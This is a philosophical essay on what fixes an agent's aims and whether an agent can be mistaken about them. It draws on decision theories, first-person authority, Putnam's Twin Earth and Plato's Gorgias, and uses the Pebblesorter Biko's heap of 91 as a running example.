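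Fix agrees that following and violating a principle can't be two activities that an agent is equally equipped to perform. If they were, the agent would need a further principle to determine which to do, and could then follow or violate that one too. But he thinks this objection would also defeat the logical reading, because moving the violation to some other possible agent doesn't change what a violation is. In his view, the mistake is to treat going wrong as an activity. Someone who can walk can also trip, whereas a goldfish can do neither. Tripping is something that can happen to people when they walk, not another skill, and it counts as a failure because of what walking is. Fix concludes that a principle is a standard for an agent's actions only if a practical error can happen in those actions.

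Lavin also objected that if every agent must be liable to practical error, nobody could be perfectly rational, because there would always be circumstances in which the agent would go wrong, and she would avoid them only by luck. Fix replies that even a perfectly rational human being depends on the world. For example, a skilled builder of sandcastles may build further back than the water has ever reached and still lose the castle to a wave from an undiscovered underwater volcano.

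I think Fix is right about tripping, but his reply doesn't give Korsgaard everything she needs.

The sandcastle builder took every means he should have taken, so his failure is not like Howard's. Fix's other examples are mostly slips, such as J. L. Austin's case of someone who hears the order "Right turn", knows right from left, and turns left. That person was still trying to obey. Slips are therefore possible even if an aim is just whatever the agent is pursuing, so they don't establish step 5. To establish it, Korsgaard needs agents who know what their aim requires and don't even try to do it.

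### Whether anyone fails in this way

Finlay denies that there are any such agents. He sets two conditions on a genuine requirement of reason: it must be possible to violate it, and it must be reasonable to expect people to comply. He starts from the simple rule that if you want something, you ought to take the means to it, and revises the rule until the expectation is reasonable:

- Nobody can expect you to do the impossible, to use means you don't know about, or to take every route to the same result. The rule should cover only what you believe to be possible and necessary.
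- Suppose you plan to give your wife a sapphire ring and could get one only by stealing it. You should be free to drop the plan, so the rule must be to take the means or give up the aim.
- You may be unable to stop wanting something, as in the case of world peace, so the rule should apply to what you intend.
- If you trip because someone has tied your shoelaces together, you may be clumsy but you aren't irrational. The rule should therefore require you to intend the means, whether or not you succeed in taking them.

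In its final form, the rule requires anyone who intends an end, and believes that some action is necessary for it, either to intend the action or to stop intending the end. Finlay finds this entirely reasonable but argues that nobody can break it. Suppose you intend to spot the kitten on the floor so that you don't step on it in the dark, and you believe you must turn on the light to do so. While you have that intention and belief, your deliberation will be directed at turning on the light, and on Finlay's account, intending to turn it on consists in this. You don't intend to startle the fish, even if you know the light will startle it, because startling it plays no part in finding the kitten. If you didn't intend to turn on the light, you would no longer intend to spot the kitten.

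On this view, a smoker who resolves never to smoke again and then knowingly lights a cigarette has abandoned his resolution, perhaps replacing it with a resolution to make this cigarette his last. Likewise, the woman at the roller coaster no longer intends to ride it when she walks away. Finlay accepts step 1, that a requirement must be one we can violate, and so concludes that there is no instrumental requirement. He suggests that when we call the smoker irrational, we are only judging a passing urge from the standpoint of his more stable desires.

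Joseph Raz objects that a person who fails to pursue the means may still have the end, and that conflict, guilt or remorse can be signs of this. Finlay answers that people also feel guilty about ends they merely desire, or believe they should have adopted. That seems right, but his own evidence about the smoker is not much stronger, since he says he can't imagine someone giving in to temptation while still intending never to smoke again, and other philosophers apparently can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports considerable agreement that a person violates some requirement if she intends an end, believes she will achieve it only if she now intends the means, and doesn't intend them. Philosophers disagree about which requirement this is and whether anyone ought to comply with it. Clear violations may also be rare. A new doctoral student who doesn't yet intend to submit her final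 paperwork isn't incoherent, since she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes.

If Finlay is right, the woman who stayed in bed on Tuesday had stopped intending to run. She had that aim from Sunday until Tuesday, though her choices alone might not have revealed it. But once it is time to act, her decision doesn't give her a standard that she can knowingly fall short of.

### Committing oneself without approving

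Howard may also have thought about the injections and decided not to have them, and so given himself the aim of avoiding them. He might then pursue that aim efficiently by cancelling appointments and ignoring the doctor's calls. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, thinks an account of the will should allow for people like this. Many of us are very good at putting off tasks we consider worthwhile, and this looks like skill in choosing means to an end we don't endorse.

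Korsgaard has difficulty explaining how people act against their judgement, because on Wallace's reading she thinks that choosing to do something involves accepting a general principle about what one has reason to do. Suppose a teacher skips a class to go to the beach. He may think the beach would be pleasant without accepting that this is any reason to skip the class. Korsgaard suggests that people who act against their judgement make an exception for the occasion. Wallace replies that if the teacher thinks the exception is permissible, he isn't acting against his judgement. If he thinks it isn't, he is violating a principle he accepts, and it is unclear what principle his choice is supposed to involve accepting.

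Wallace proposes instead that to choose is to commit oneself to a plan to do a certain thing, in certain circumstances, for a certain purpose. Such plans usually reflect the agent's view of what would be best, but they don't have to. He agrees with Korsgaard that a choice is the agent's own only if the agent could fail to follow through on it. This requires the plan to be general enough that later conduct could fall short of it, but it doesn't require the agent to think the plan is good.

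This is the more plausible account of how decisions settle aims. A man who has decided on revenge is trying to get revenge, even if he is ashamed of it. On this account, Howard's error is also different. If he has resolved to refuse the injections, he is carrying out his plan correctly, and his error is that he adopted a plan he judges to be worse.

### Whether the decision itself can be mistaken

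The instrumental principle can't show that a decision was mistaken. In Finlay's final version, people can comply with it by giving up the end, so if Howard had decided to live past fifty, he could comply by deciding not to. To criticise him for that, we need a standard for ends as well as means. Korsgaard concludes that reason can require us to take means only if it also requires us to have certain ends.

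Some decisions are open to criticism because they frustrate the agent's other aims. Atheist Ethicist's *Korsgaard 03* (2018), a blog post, accepts that Howard has more reason to refuse the injections, given his fear. But the fear thwarts many of his other desires, so he also has reason to get rid of it, for instance through therapy. This is sensible advice for Howard, but it wouldn't help with someone whose aims fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. Pressing the button is coherent with everything else about him.

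We could also compare a decision with the agent's own judgement, as Wallace does. That accounts for Howard and the teacher at the beach, but not for someone who spends a decade seeking a promotion she wrongly believes is worth having, because her decision and her judgement agree. To say that she was mistaken, we have to appeal to what is really worth pursuing, whatever she thinks, or to something like the reasons Chang thinks we have before we commit ourselves.

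A decision can be wrong by such a standard and still be what the agent decided. The madman is wrong to aim at nuclear war, but he does aim at it. The mother who gave her two children equal help with schoolwork, although only one of them struggled, seems to have made a different mistake. She may have been right to aim at fairness but wrong about what fairness included. A defender of the decision view can say that she decided to be fair and that giving equal help was only her way of doing so. But this makes her mistaken only if the fairness she decided on already excluded equal help for children with unequal needs, and she may never have considered that question. If she had decided to count equal help as fair, then on the decision view equal help would have been part of her aim, and she would have made no mistake.

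### Biko's decision

Biko decided to build a heap of 91, built it and approved of it. He neither failed to carry out his plan nor adopted it against his judgement. If he had resolved to build a heap of 101 and given up at 91 because he was tired, Korsgaard and Wallace could say he had failed by a standard he had set himself, while Finlay would say he had changed his mind.

On Chang's account, Biko's commitment to building heaps of 91 could have given him a new reason to build them, but only if his existing reasons left the matter open. If the standard by which he accepted 23 and 29 already ruled out 91, his commitment would not have changed that. We would need to know what that standard was, and he didn't create it by deciding on 91.

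The best argument that he made a mistake is that, like the mother, he had the more general aim of building correct heaps. It isn't clear that he ever decided on this aim, since Pebblesorters care about nothing else. Even if he did, he couldn't have said what made a heap correct, so nothing he decided settles whether his aim included heaps of 91.

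## Aims as what an agent sincerely says it wants

If a woman is searching a cupboard, the easiest way to find out what she is looking for is to ask her. If she says she wants the torch, you may know better than she does where it is, but it would be odd to tell her that she is really looking for candles. Philosophers call this presumption in her favour first-person authority, and most of them accept that people are usually right about what they are trying to do. But avowals could settle aims only if a stronger claim were true, namely that sincerely saying or thinking you have an aim makes it true that you have it.

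### The shopping list

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in a certain sense, roughly that of asking for the agent's reason. "For no particular reason" is an acceptable answer, but an agent who replies "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects the question. If a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's, the question applies to his sawing a plank but not to his sawing Smith's plank.

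A man who is sawing knows that he is sawing without looking at his hands, which Anscombe calls non-observational knowledge. People also know without looking that their body jerked as they were falling asleep, but they would need observation to know what made it jerk, whereas the man can say why he is sawing without it. Anscombe compares an agent's knowledge of what he is doing with that of someone who directs a project without seeing it, and then asks how the director can have knowledge if nobody carries out his orders. The director would be wrong about what was happening on the site, but he could still be right about what he was trying to get built.

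*Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (Frost, 2012) quotes in full Anscombe's best-known example, in which a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man's list says butter and he buys margarine. If the detective has written "butter", his record is wrong and he should change it. But the shopper can't correct his own mistake by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list, because the mistake is in what he did, which makes it a mistake in performance. The same would be true if his wife had written the list, except that the list would then be an order and not an expression of his intention.

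Many philosophers have taken the example to show that beliefs ought to fit the world, while the world ought to fit our intentions. Frost thinks this pairing is misleading, because a mistake in judgement is a fault in a state of mind, whereas a mistake in performance is a fault in an event, such as buying the margarine. Either way, the margarine is no evidence that the man was wrong when he said he was getting butter. So on an avowal view, unlike the choice view, we can say that the woman who tapped her manager's name was trying to message her sister, because that is what she would have said if asked.

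Anscombe says the mistake is in the performance if the mismatch between list and basket is the only thing wrong. But if the man is baking for a guest who can't eat dairy products, writing "butter" was a mistake even if he then buys exactly what he wrote, because the list has to suit the cake. Biko's heap had the 91 pebbles he meant it to have, so if he made a mistake, it was in what he intended.

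Anscombe also asks whether people can determine their intentions just by saying what they are. In her example, a man pumps water into a house, knowing that it will poison the people inside, and says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. If this is true, he did not poison them intentionally on her definition, but it may not be true. She holds that nobody can claim to be doing one thing in order to bring about another while admitting that the first won't bring about the second. So if the man put down the pump handle as soon as he heard that the poison had been filtered out, we would have good reason to doubt that he was only doing his job.

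### How much authority a speaker has

Wright (1998), in *Self-knowledge*, distinguishes two sorts of avowal. Someone who sincerely says "I have a headache" and understands the words cannot be mistaken. "I hope that noise stops soon" is different because hopes, beliefs, desires and intentions are about something, and people can deceive themselves about them. We can set aside a sincere avowal of this sort if accepting it would stop us making the best sense of what the person does.

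Even so, Wright thinks that people have an authority about their own attitudes that they cannot lose. If your colour vision is poor enough, I may come to distrust everything you tell me about colours. But I can't suppose that you are sincere and understand your words, yet are usually wrong about what you hope, believe, fear and intend. If I thought that, I would have stopped regarding you as someone with hopes and intentions.

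Wright raises two objections to the natural explanation, which is that each of us can look into our own mind and nobody else can. He first compares this with a person looking into a kaleidoscope and reporting the patterns. We have to take his word for it during his turn, but someone else could have the next turn, and nobody else can take a turn at avowing my wants. Wright draws the second objection from Ludwig Wittgenstein. If expecting a visitor were an event I watched in my mind, it would have happened or not, whatever I did afterwards. Yet if I say I am expecting a visitor and then lock up the house and leave for the week, people will reasonably doubt that I was.

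Philosophers have therefore looked for explanations of first-person authority that don't involve inner observation. All of the explanations below allow for lies and slips of the tongue, since speakers have this authority only when they are sincere and say what they intend to say. The explanations differ over self-deception and over whether an avowal settles anything.

### Avowing as expressing

A prisoner who rattles the bars of his cell shows that he wants to get out. He isn't reporting his desire, and he didn't have to discover it first. According to simple expressivism, saying "I want to get out" expresses his desire in the same way, and is no more true or false than the rattling. Minds Online's *Expression and Meaning*, a talk by the philosopher Dorit Bar-On, describes the view as likening such avowals to moans, grimaces and giggles.

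Expressivists face an obvious difficulty, because the prisoner can also say "If I want to get out, I'd better behave", where "I want to get out" must be something that could be true. Wright thinks they can answer this, since "I promise to be on time" also fits after "if", although someone who says it on its own is normally making a promise, not describing one. He finds another case decisive against expressivism. A secret agent under torture gives no sign of pain, but his torturers have instruments that show he is in agony. If avowals are only expressions, any real knowledge the agent has of his pain must rest on the same evidence as theirs. He can't see the instruments, so he would know less about his pain than they do, which is absurd.

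Bar-On's *Speaking My Mind* keeps the comparison with natural expressions but drops the claim that avowals are neither true nor false. On this view, someone who says "I'm so happy" directly expresses her happiness and also says something true about herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) explains that, on Bar-On's view, she speaks without first judging that she is happy, and the happiness itself can give her a reason to say so.

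This rules out misreading the evidence about oneself, because the speaker isn't relying on evidence, but it doesn't rule out self-deception. Bar-On claims only that avowals have this special backing when they are true. Suppose a man sincerely says that he wants to make peace with his brother, when all he wants is to think of himself as forgiving. He is expressing something other than the desire he names.

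If Bar-On is right, avowals don't settle an agent's aims. The prisoner wanted to get out before he said so, just as a pain comes before the wince, and he would have wanted it even if he had kept quiet. His words are still unusually direct evidence of what he wants.

### Avowing as making up one's mind

The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that if someone asks you whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about the state of the world and not about yourself. Richard Moran bases an account of self-knowledge on this. He argues that we couldn't reason at all unless we were entitled to assume that our attitudes follow our reasons, and that we are therefore entitled to answer questions about our attitudes by considering the reasons for them. A woman who is asked whether she intends to take a job in Leeds can answer by thinking about the job and the city. If she concludes that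 she will take it, she makes it true that she intends to.

On this account, a person who has just made up her mind doesn't have to find out what she has concluded. But her attitudes may fail to follow her reasons. The man with the brother may conclude that the two of them ought to be reconciled, say that he intends to ring his brother, and then find an excuse not to every weekend for a year. If his conclusion never became an intention, he was deceiving himself, and relying on the entitlement Moran describes led him to a false belief about what he intended.

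Nishi Shah and David Velleman also object that thinking about whether there will be a war may give you a new belief instead of revealing the one you already had. The same applies to aims. After studying his table of lottery tickets, Savage said he had corrected an error about what he preferred. Moran's account would give him authority over what he preferred after thinking it through, but not over whether he had preferred it all along.

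Some philosophers put more weight on the commitment a speaker makes. Victoria McGeer argues that someone who says "I want to go to the beach" commits herself to acting accordingly, so people's statements about what they want come true partly because they live up to them. *Expressing First-Person Authority* is more explicit about the speaker's power, holding that a person who ascribes an attitude to herself normally expresses her authority to determine what that attitude is.

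A sincere statement of this sort can settle an agent's aim, but only because making it is a way of deciding on that aim. The statement therefore has the same limits as a decision.

### When the judgement makes the fact

Wright has also defended the idea that what people intend depends partly on what they judge about themselves. According to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, he starts from the biconditional that a person intends to do something if and only if she judges that she intends to. He thinks this claim, suitably qualified, can be known without investigating anybody. It would be a remarkable coincidence if people's intentions and their judgements about them were independent and still had to agree. Wright explains the agreement by proposing that the judgements help to determine the intentions.

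In *Self-knowledge*, Wright considers a related position that he calls the Default View. On this view, we have to accept what a person is willing to avow, and ascribe no other attitudes to her, unless we can make better sense of her by doing otherwise. This rule is supposed to be part of what it is to have attitudes, so it doesn't depend on her seeing her own mind clearly.

The Default View allows for self-deception. If the man makes excuses for a year, we may make better sense of him by supposing that he doesn't want to see his brother, and then his avowal no longer stands. But the view rules out someone who is sincere and articulate but wrong about nearly everything she wants. Wright is not satisfied with the view as it stands, because he thinks it amounts to an invitation to stop asking for an explanation unless somebody can say why people's judgements about what they want should determine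 the facts and not merely track them.

Of the three explanations, this one gives the sincere speaker the most power to settle her aims without making a fresh decision. But if I judge that I intend to make a correct heap, my judgement can help settle that I intend this only if "correct heap" already has a meaning in my thinking. Paul Boghossian raised a similar objection to Wright. One reply is that Wright never meant to explain where meaning comes from. That may rescue his account of intention, but then something other than the judgement must determine which heaps count as correct.

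### Finding out what one wants

Krista Lawlor describes a woman, Katherine, who catches herself thinking "have another" as she stands by her son's crib. The thought might be a real longing for another child or an idle daydream, and she can't tell which from having it. So she imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and infers that she does want another child. Lawlor, Quassim Cassam and Peter Carruthers all think we often learn what we want by interpreting ourselves this way.

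They have a good argument, which starts from what a want is. On most accounts, wanting lemonade consists partly in being disposed to go to the fridge if you think there is some there, and to be pleased at the prospect of drinking it. It is hard to see how anyone could detect all that by looking inward. Carruthers goes further than the others, and thinks we work out our own thoughts and wants with the same mental system that evolved for understanding other people. That system uses sensory information, including the words we hear in our heads, together with what we know about the situation.

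Wright agrees that such discoveries happen. His example is Jane Austen's Emma, who hears that her friend Harriet loves Mr Knightley, is more upset than she can account for, and after a few minutes' thought realises that she wants him to marry nobody but herself. Wright accepts that a real person could easily be wrong about what she wants in such a case. But he argues that Emma's evidence includes her dismay at Harriet's love, which she didn't have to infer. He concludes that interpretation has to start from attitudes we know about without interpreting ourselves. Carruthers can reply that Emma interpreted her dismay too, but too fast to notice, and that she could work out what she was upset about from the conversation she was having, though not from her racing heart alone.

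Sydney Shoemaker doubts that someone could be rational and yet know her own mind only by inference, if at all. Such a person might watch herself take an aspirin and not grasp that she was in pain. Moran adds that someone who has to infer her wants from evidence is alienated from them. The philosopher Annalisa Coliva, in The Brains Blog's *First-Personal Self-Knowledge*, doubts that first-personal self-knowledge comes from any procedure, because people can fail to carry one out. Hilary Kornblith and Cassam answer that arguments like Shoemaker's assume a more perfect rationality than humans have. It also seems no objection to Lawlor that Katherine is somewhat alienated from her desire, since that is why she is wondering about it.

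The two sides may be describing different cases. Katherine is trying to find out about a desire she hasn't yet acted on. The shopper doesn't infer that he wants butter from seeing himself walk towards the dairy shelf. Some philosophers accept that we have several ways of knowing our own minds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this would make many of the theories compatible. Some well-known experiments suggest that people are often wrong about why they prefer one thing to another, but they may still know which one they prefer. Where Lawlor is right, though, the avowal doesn't settle what the agent wants. If Katherine wants another child, she wanted one before she worked it out, and if she has misread her feelings, saying that she wants one won't correct the error.

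### What "correct heaps" covers

If someone had asked Biko what he was trying to make, he would have said "a correct heap". We should believe him, whichever explanation of first-person authority we accept. He could also have said, with equal authority, that he was making a heap of 91. But he wanted a heap of 91 only because he thought it was correct, just as the shopper wrote "butter" only because he thought he needed it for the cake.

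That authority doesn't extend to his proclamation about 91, which was a claim about a heap. So from his avowal we learn the description he was trying to satisfy, but not which heaps fit it.

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a speaker's beliefs don't always settle what a word refers to. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam imagines a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O but a different compound, XYZ. The people there call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart, so a man on Earth and his double could have had the same beliefs about what they called water. Putnam argues that they were still referring to different things, because each had learned the word from local samples and used it for whatever was the same liquid as those. If the man from Earth had woken up on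 the other planet, asked for water and drunk a glass of XYZ, he would have been wrong to think he had got what he asked for.

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke similarly argues that fool's gold isn't gold, however closely it resembles it, and that we could even discover that gold isn't yellow. Suppose a prospector says he is looking for gold, comes home with a sack of fool's gold and celebrates. He was sincere and right about what he was looking for, but he failed to find it. His contentment doesn't change that because, as Wittgenstein objected to Bertrand Russell, what ends a person's want may not be what they wanted.

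Tyler Burge and John Heil hold that a person can recognise his own attitude without identifying the outside facts that make it the attitude it is. On their view, the prospector could have known what he wanted without knowing what gold was. The man in 1750 knew that he wanted water, although he had never heard of hydrogen. In the same way, Biko could know that he wanted correct heaps without knowing what connected the word "correct" with some sizes and not others.

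What an agent says he wants could be true even if he is mistaken about what his aim includes. Suppose the early Pebblesorters learned the word "correct" from heaps of 7, 23 and 29 pebbles, and used it for any heap of the same kind. If that kind is heaps with a prime number of pebbles, then Biko told the truth, without misspeaking or deceiving himself, when he said he wanted a correct heap, but he failed to build one.

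The comparison with gold is weaker than it looks. Samples of gold share an atomic structure that explains their weight, colour and melting behaviour, so that structure is an obvious candidate for what makes something the same stuff. There is no such candidate for the small heaps, because they also fit the simpler rule about twos, threes and fives, which 91 passes. Even with gold, the samples alone don't settle what is meant. A gold ring is also a piece of metal and a piece of jewellery, so someone who points at it and says "more of that" means gold only if they are interested in the substance. Biko would need something similar that favoured primes over the simpler rule, and he couldn't have told us what it was.

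Putnam also relied on experts. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his words still referred to different trees because he was willing to defer to people who could. Biko had no such experts, because he was a leader and the other Pebblesorters deferred to him. Perhaps he would have deferred to the scholars who, centuries later, rejected heaps of 91 pebbles, had he met them. But a Heap Relativist will say that the scholars had started using the word differently, and nothing in Biko's avowal shows otherwise.

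What a word refers to can also differ from what its user wants. A mask-maker who wants something shiny may say he is looking for gold, yet not mind learning that he has bought fool's gold, because it looks just as good on the mask. We can't tell from what Biko says he wants whether he too wouldn't have minded seven rows of thirteen, because either way he would have sincerely said beforehand that he wanted a correct heap.

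## Aims as what is really best for the agent

Biko chose to build a heap of 91 and sincerely called it correct, but that doesn't settle whether it was the kind of heap he was aiming to build. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that people want what is really good for them, even if they are mistaken about what that is. On this view, people often do exactly as they chose without doing what they wanted, even if they are pleased with the result.

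In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates is talking to Polus, a student of the orator Gorgias. Polus thinks that good orators have more power than anyone else in their cities because, like tyrants, they can have people killed or banished and can seize their property. Socrates replies that orators and tyrants have the least power of anyone, because they do whatever they think best but almost nothing that they want. Polus calls this "shocking, nay, monstrous" in W.R.M. Lamb's 1925 translation.

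### Four claims about power

By this point, according to Brown and Shaw (2024), in *Socrates and Coherent Desire*, Socrates has drawn four claims from Polus that can't all be true:

- Power is being able to do what one wants.
- Doing what one wants is just doing what one thinks best.
- People who lack intelligence harm themselves when they do what they think best.
- Power is good for the person who has it.

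If doing what one wants is just doing what one thinks best, then power is the ability to do what one thinks best. But people without intelligence harm themselves by using that ability, so power isn't good for them. This contradicts the claim that power is good for whoever has it.

Polus could escape by admitting that power ruins some people. But he admires oratory because he thinks it lets orators live well, so he would be giving up the point he most wants to defend. Wolfsdorf (2008) adds in *Gorgias 466a4–468e5* that Socrates is spelling out what Polus meant by "power", not claiming that everything we call power benefits its owner. Polus could also insist that orators are intelligent, but he doesn't try to prove it when Socrates invites him to. Socrates therefore attacks the claim that doing what one wants is just doing what one thinks best.

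### How a tyrant can fail to do what he wants

The argument goes like this:

1. When people do one thing for the sake of another, they want the second thing and not the first. A patient who swallows a painful medicine wants to be healthy, and a merchant who risks a sea voyage wants to be rich.
2. Everything is good, bad or in between. Wisdom, health and wealth are good. Walking, sailing, sticks and stones are in between, because they are sometimes good, sometimes bad and sometimes neither.
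3. People do in-between things for the sake of good things. Anyone who kills, banishes or confiscates does so because he thinks it is better for him.
4. So nobody wants simply to kill or banish. We want to do these things if they are beneficial, and we don't want to if they are harmful.
5. A tyrant may banish someone because he thinks it is better for himself, when it is really worse. He then does what he thinks best, but he doesn't do what he wants.

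The first step sounds too strong, since the patient in some sense wants to swallow the medicine. Socrates softens it in the fourth step, and Wolfsdorf takes him to mean that we want such actions only as means.

*Desire and Great Power in the Gorgias* separates two ways the tyrant might go wrong. His act may be an ineffective means to his end, or the end may not be worth pursuing. A patient who takes the wrong medicine makes a mistake about means. Archelaus of Macedonia, Polus's main example of a tyrant, seems to have made no such mistake. He killed his uncle, cousin and half-brother, and he got the throne. If he failed to do what he wanted, it must be because having the throne in that way was bad for him.

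Wolfsdorf thinks this passage concerns only mistakes about means, because Socrates accepts a conventional list of good things and never asks whether wealth belongs on it. Brown and Shaw reply that elsewhere Socrates says wealth harms people who use it foolishly. In that case wealth is really an in-between thing, and a merchant who sails for money and makes a fortune may still lack what he wanted. On either reading, Polus has agreed only that a tyrant doesn't do what he wants if his killings are bad for him. Socrates still has to argue, as he does later, that injustice is the worst thing that can happen to a person's soul.

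### From what seems good to what is good

Barney, in *Plato on the Desire for the Good*, distinguishes two theses in Plato, the Appearance thesis that people desire what they think is good and the Reality thesis that they desire only what is in fact good. Socrates' argument seems to start from the first and end with the second. Barney places the shift in the fourth step, where Socrates says that we want to do these things if they are beneficial.

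Archelaus could accept that sentence, meaning that if he came to think the killings wouldn't benefit him, he would stop wanting to carry them out. Socrates concludes instead that if the killings won't in fact benefit Archelaus, he doesn't want to carry them out now, even though he thinks they will benefit him. The scholar Kevin McTighe called this a fallacy. He argued that the premise that people desire good things describes what they want as they themselves see it, while the conclusion depends on what really is good. For example, Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta, who is his mother, but in the most natural sense he doesn't want to marry his mother.

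Wolfsdorf replies that Socrates is talking about real goods throughout. Socrates asked Polus which things are good, not which things people think are good. This reading removes the fallacy but weakens the premise, which is then only that people generally act to get things that really are good, such as health and wealth. A premise about what people generally do can't settle the aim of someone who is after something harmful.

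The dispute also depends on whether the condition that an act be good applies to the wanting or to what is wanted. Heinemann, in his notes to *Grg. 466A-468E (Zeyl's tr.)*, applies it to the wanting, so that whether we want to banish someone depends on whether banishing him is beneficial. Chafets (2021), in *The Good and Its Guises*, makes it part of what we want. On his reading, the tyrant wants to banish his enemy provided that doing so is good. If a customer orders a coffee provided that it is decaffeinated and the waiter brings ordinary coffee, she hasn't got what she ordered, even if she enjoys it and never finds out. Similarly, a tyrant who banishes his enemy when doing so is not good fails to do what he wants, because the desire he really has includes that condition.

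This is the neatest repair of the argument, but it requires every desire we act on to carry such a condition, and many people who order coffee want it unconditionally. It also isn't obvious that the tyrant has failed at anything. If you bet on a horse and the race never takes place, you neither win nor lose. Perhaps the tyrant's desire lapses in the same way when its condition isn't met. Socrates could still say that the tyrant doesn't do what he wants, but he would have less reason to say that the tyrant's desire had been frustrated.

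### Wanting the real good, or wanting on reflection

Terry Penner accepts the Reality thesis without qualification. In a passage Wolfsdorf quotes, Penner says that parents usually want what is best for their children rather than whatever they happen to think best, because only a very obtuse parent would assume that the two were likely to coincide. He asks why people shouldn't want the same thing for themselves. Wolfsdorf illustrates the consequence with John, who would in fact be happy if he married an heiress and who wrongly believes that Mary is one. We would normally say that John wants to marry Mary, but on Penner's reading he doesn't, because marrying her won't bring him the happiness he is really after.

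The comparison with parents is persuasive because a good parent is grateful for correction. Penner's reading also more than meets the error requirement, since an agent could think for a lifetime, never find fault with what he did, and still have failed to get what he wanted. But the reading fits some desires much better than others. Barney observes that you can want to go to the best restaurant in Chinatown, whichever it turns out to be. That desire feels different from wanting the noodles in front of you, and it is hard to believe that every desire is like the one for the best restaurant.

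A further difficulty is that Penner's reading gives everybody the same ultimate aim. Archelaus and Socrates both want what is really best for them, and differ only in their beliefs about it. We can explain the murders as the result of a desire for a good life and a false belief about how to get one. But we can no longer say that Archelaus wanted his relatives dead, and we have to look at his beliefs and plans to find what he was trying to do that Socrates wasn't.

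Brown and Shaw try to stay closer to the agent's own point of view. They start from an odd remark Socrates makes about belief. Polus asks whether doing what one thinks best isn't great power. Socrates answers that Polus himself says it isn't, and Polus protests that he says it is. Socrates means that Polus would reject his own claim if he thought through everything else he believes. Similarly, when a friend speaks scornfully of a colleague she has cherished for years, we tell her that she doesn't really think that.

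In the same way, they argue, a person wants something in Socrates' sense if, given her present desires and beliefs, it would seem best to her once she had reasoned them into a consistent whole. A man might banish his enemy for revenge without thinking that revenge is good in all circumstances. With very little reflection, he would agree that he wants to live well and cares about revenge only as far as it fits with that. He already wants to live well, because he already has the attitudes that would lead him to say so.

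This explains why the want belongs to the tyrant. To explain why its object is really good, Brown and Shaw attribute two further beliefs to Socrates. Everyone he has questioned shares certain convictions, and he expects anyone who reasons from them consistently to reach the truth, including the truth that injustice makes a good life impossible. He also thinks that a well-ordered soul, one whose attitudes agree with one another, is the human good.

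Few people today would grant Socrates both beliefs, and without them the two readings can disagree about what someone wants. The madman in the earlier example wants above all to start a nuclear war, and his other aims all fit with this one. Penner would say that he wants what is really good and is horribly wrong about what it is. Brown and Shaw's Socrates would have to say that the madman's aims do conflict, and that enough questioning would bring this out. If it didn't, then in their sense he would want the war. Brown and Shaw also object that if what a tyrant wants depends on what is really good, and not on how he sees things, it is unclear why what he thinks best shouldn't depend on it too, even though Socrates says that tyrants succeed in doing what they think best.

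Barney herself takes the Reality thesis to clarify the Appearance thesis. When I pursue something because I think it is good, I pursue it as something that is good, not as something that seems good to me, and I want to be right about it. In the *Republic*, Socrates says that many people are content with the appearance of justice, but nobody is content with the appearance of good. A desire is then like a prediction, which belongs to the person who makes it but can still turn out false. Barney admits that on this interpretation Archelaus does in one sense want what he gets. He fails only in that his particular desires miss the good he was aiming at when he formed them.

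### Aristotle on wish

Aristotle faces the same choice in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he asks whether wish, meaning the desire for an end, is for the good or for the apparent good. If it is for the good, then someone who chooses badly wasn't wishing for what he went after, the conclusion Polus found monstrous. If it is for the apparent good, then nothing is by nature an object of wish, and each person wishes only for what seems good to him.

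Aristotle answers that the object of wish is, without qualification, the good, but for each person it is what appears good. What is good appears good to a good person, while anything might appear good to a bad one. He compares this with health, where what is really wholesome is wholesome for people in good condition, while other things suit the sick, who also misjudge what is bitter, sweet or hot. He adds that most people go wrong because pleasure appears good to them when it isn't.

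This seems the better account of Archelaus. He wished for the throne because it appeared good to him, and he was wrong to wish for it. On this account, how things appear to the agent settles his aim, and we judge that aim by the real good. Aristotle can therefore say both that the madman's end is nuclear war and that the madman is mistaken about the end. But Aristotle says less about the case that matters most for Biko, in which someone seems to be wrong about what his own aim already included.

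### Seeing some good in what one pursues

Many later philosophers kept only a weak version of the Appearance thesis, known as the guise of the good. On this view, an agent sees whatever it desires or intentionally pursues as good in at least one respect. The agent needn't think it morally good, or the best thing available. Anscombe, who defended a thesis of this kind in *Intention*, imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. If he can't tell us anything desirable about having one, we have trouble understanding what he means by saying he wants it.

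The obvious counterexample is Satan in John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who says, "Evil be thou my Good". As Barney reports, Anscombe thought that even Satan could reasonably be asked what was good about that, and would answer that he keeps his liberty by refusing to submit. But if anything that attracts an agent counts as good, the thesis may amount only to the claim that people desire what they find desirable. Thomas Hobbes held that "good" is just our name for whatever we desire. Barney thinks that Plato avoids this problem by reversing the explanation, so that we desire things because we already take them to be good.

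Velleman rejects the thesis that we desire things only by seeing them as good in *The Guise of the Good* (1992). He objects that a Satan who can want evil only by finding something good in it is still at heart a lover of the good. His main argument compares desire with belief. To believe that it is raining is to regard it as true that it is raining, but we also regard things as true when we imagine them or assume them for the sake of argument. Belief differs from these because it aims at getting the truth right. To desire something is to regard it as something to be brought about, and Velleman sees no reason why this must involve thinking it good. He suggests that if desire has to get anything right, it is whether the thing is attainable. That would explain why we can wish that the past had been different but can't set about changing it.

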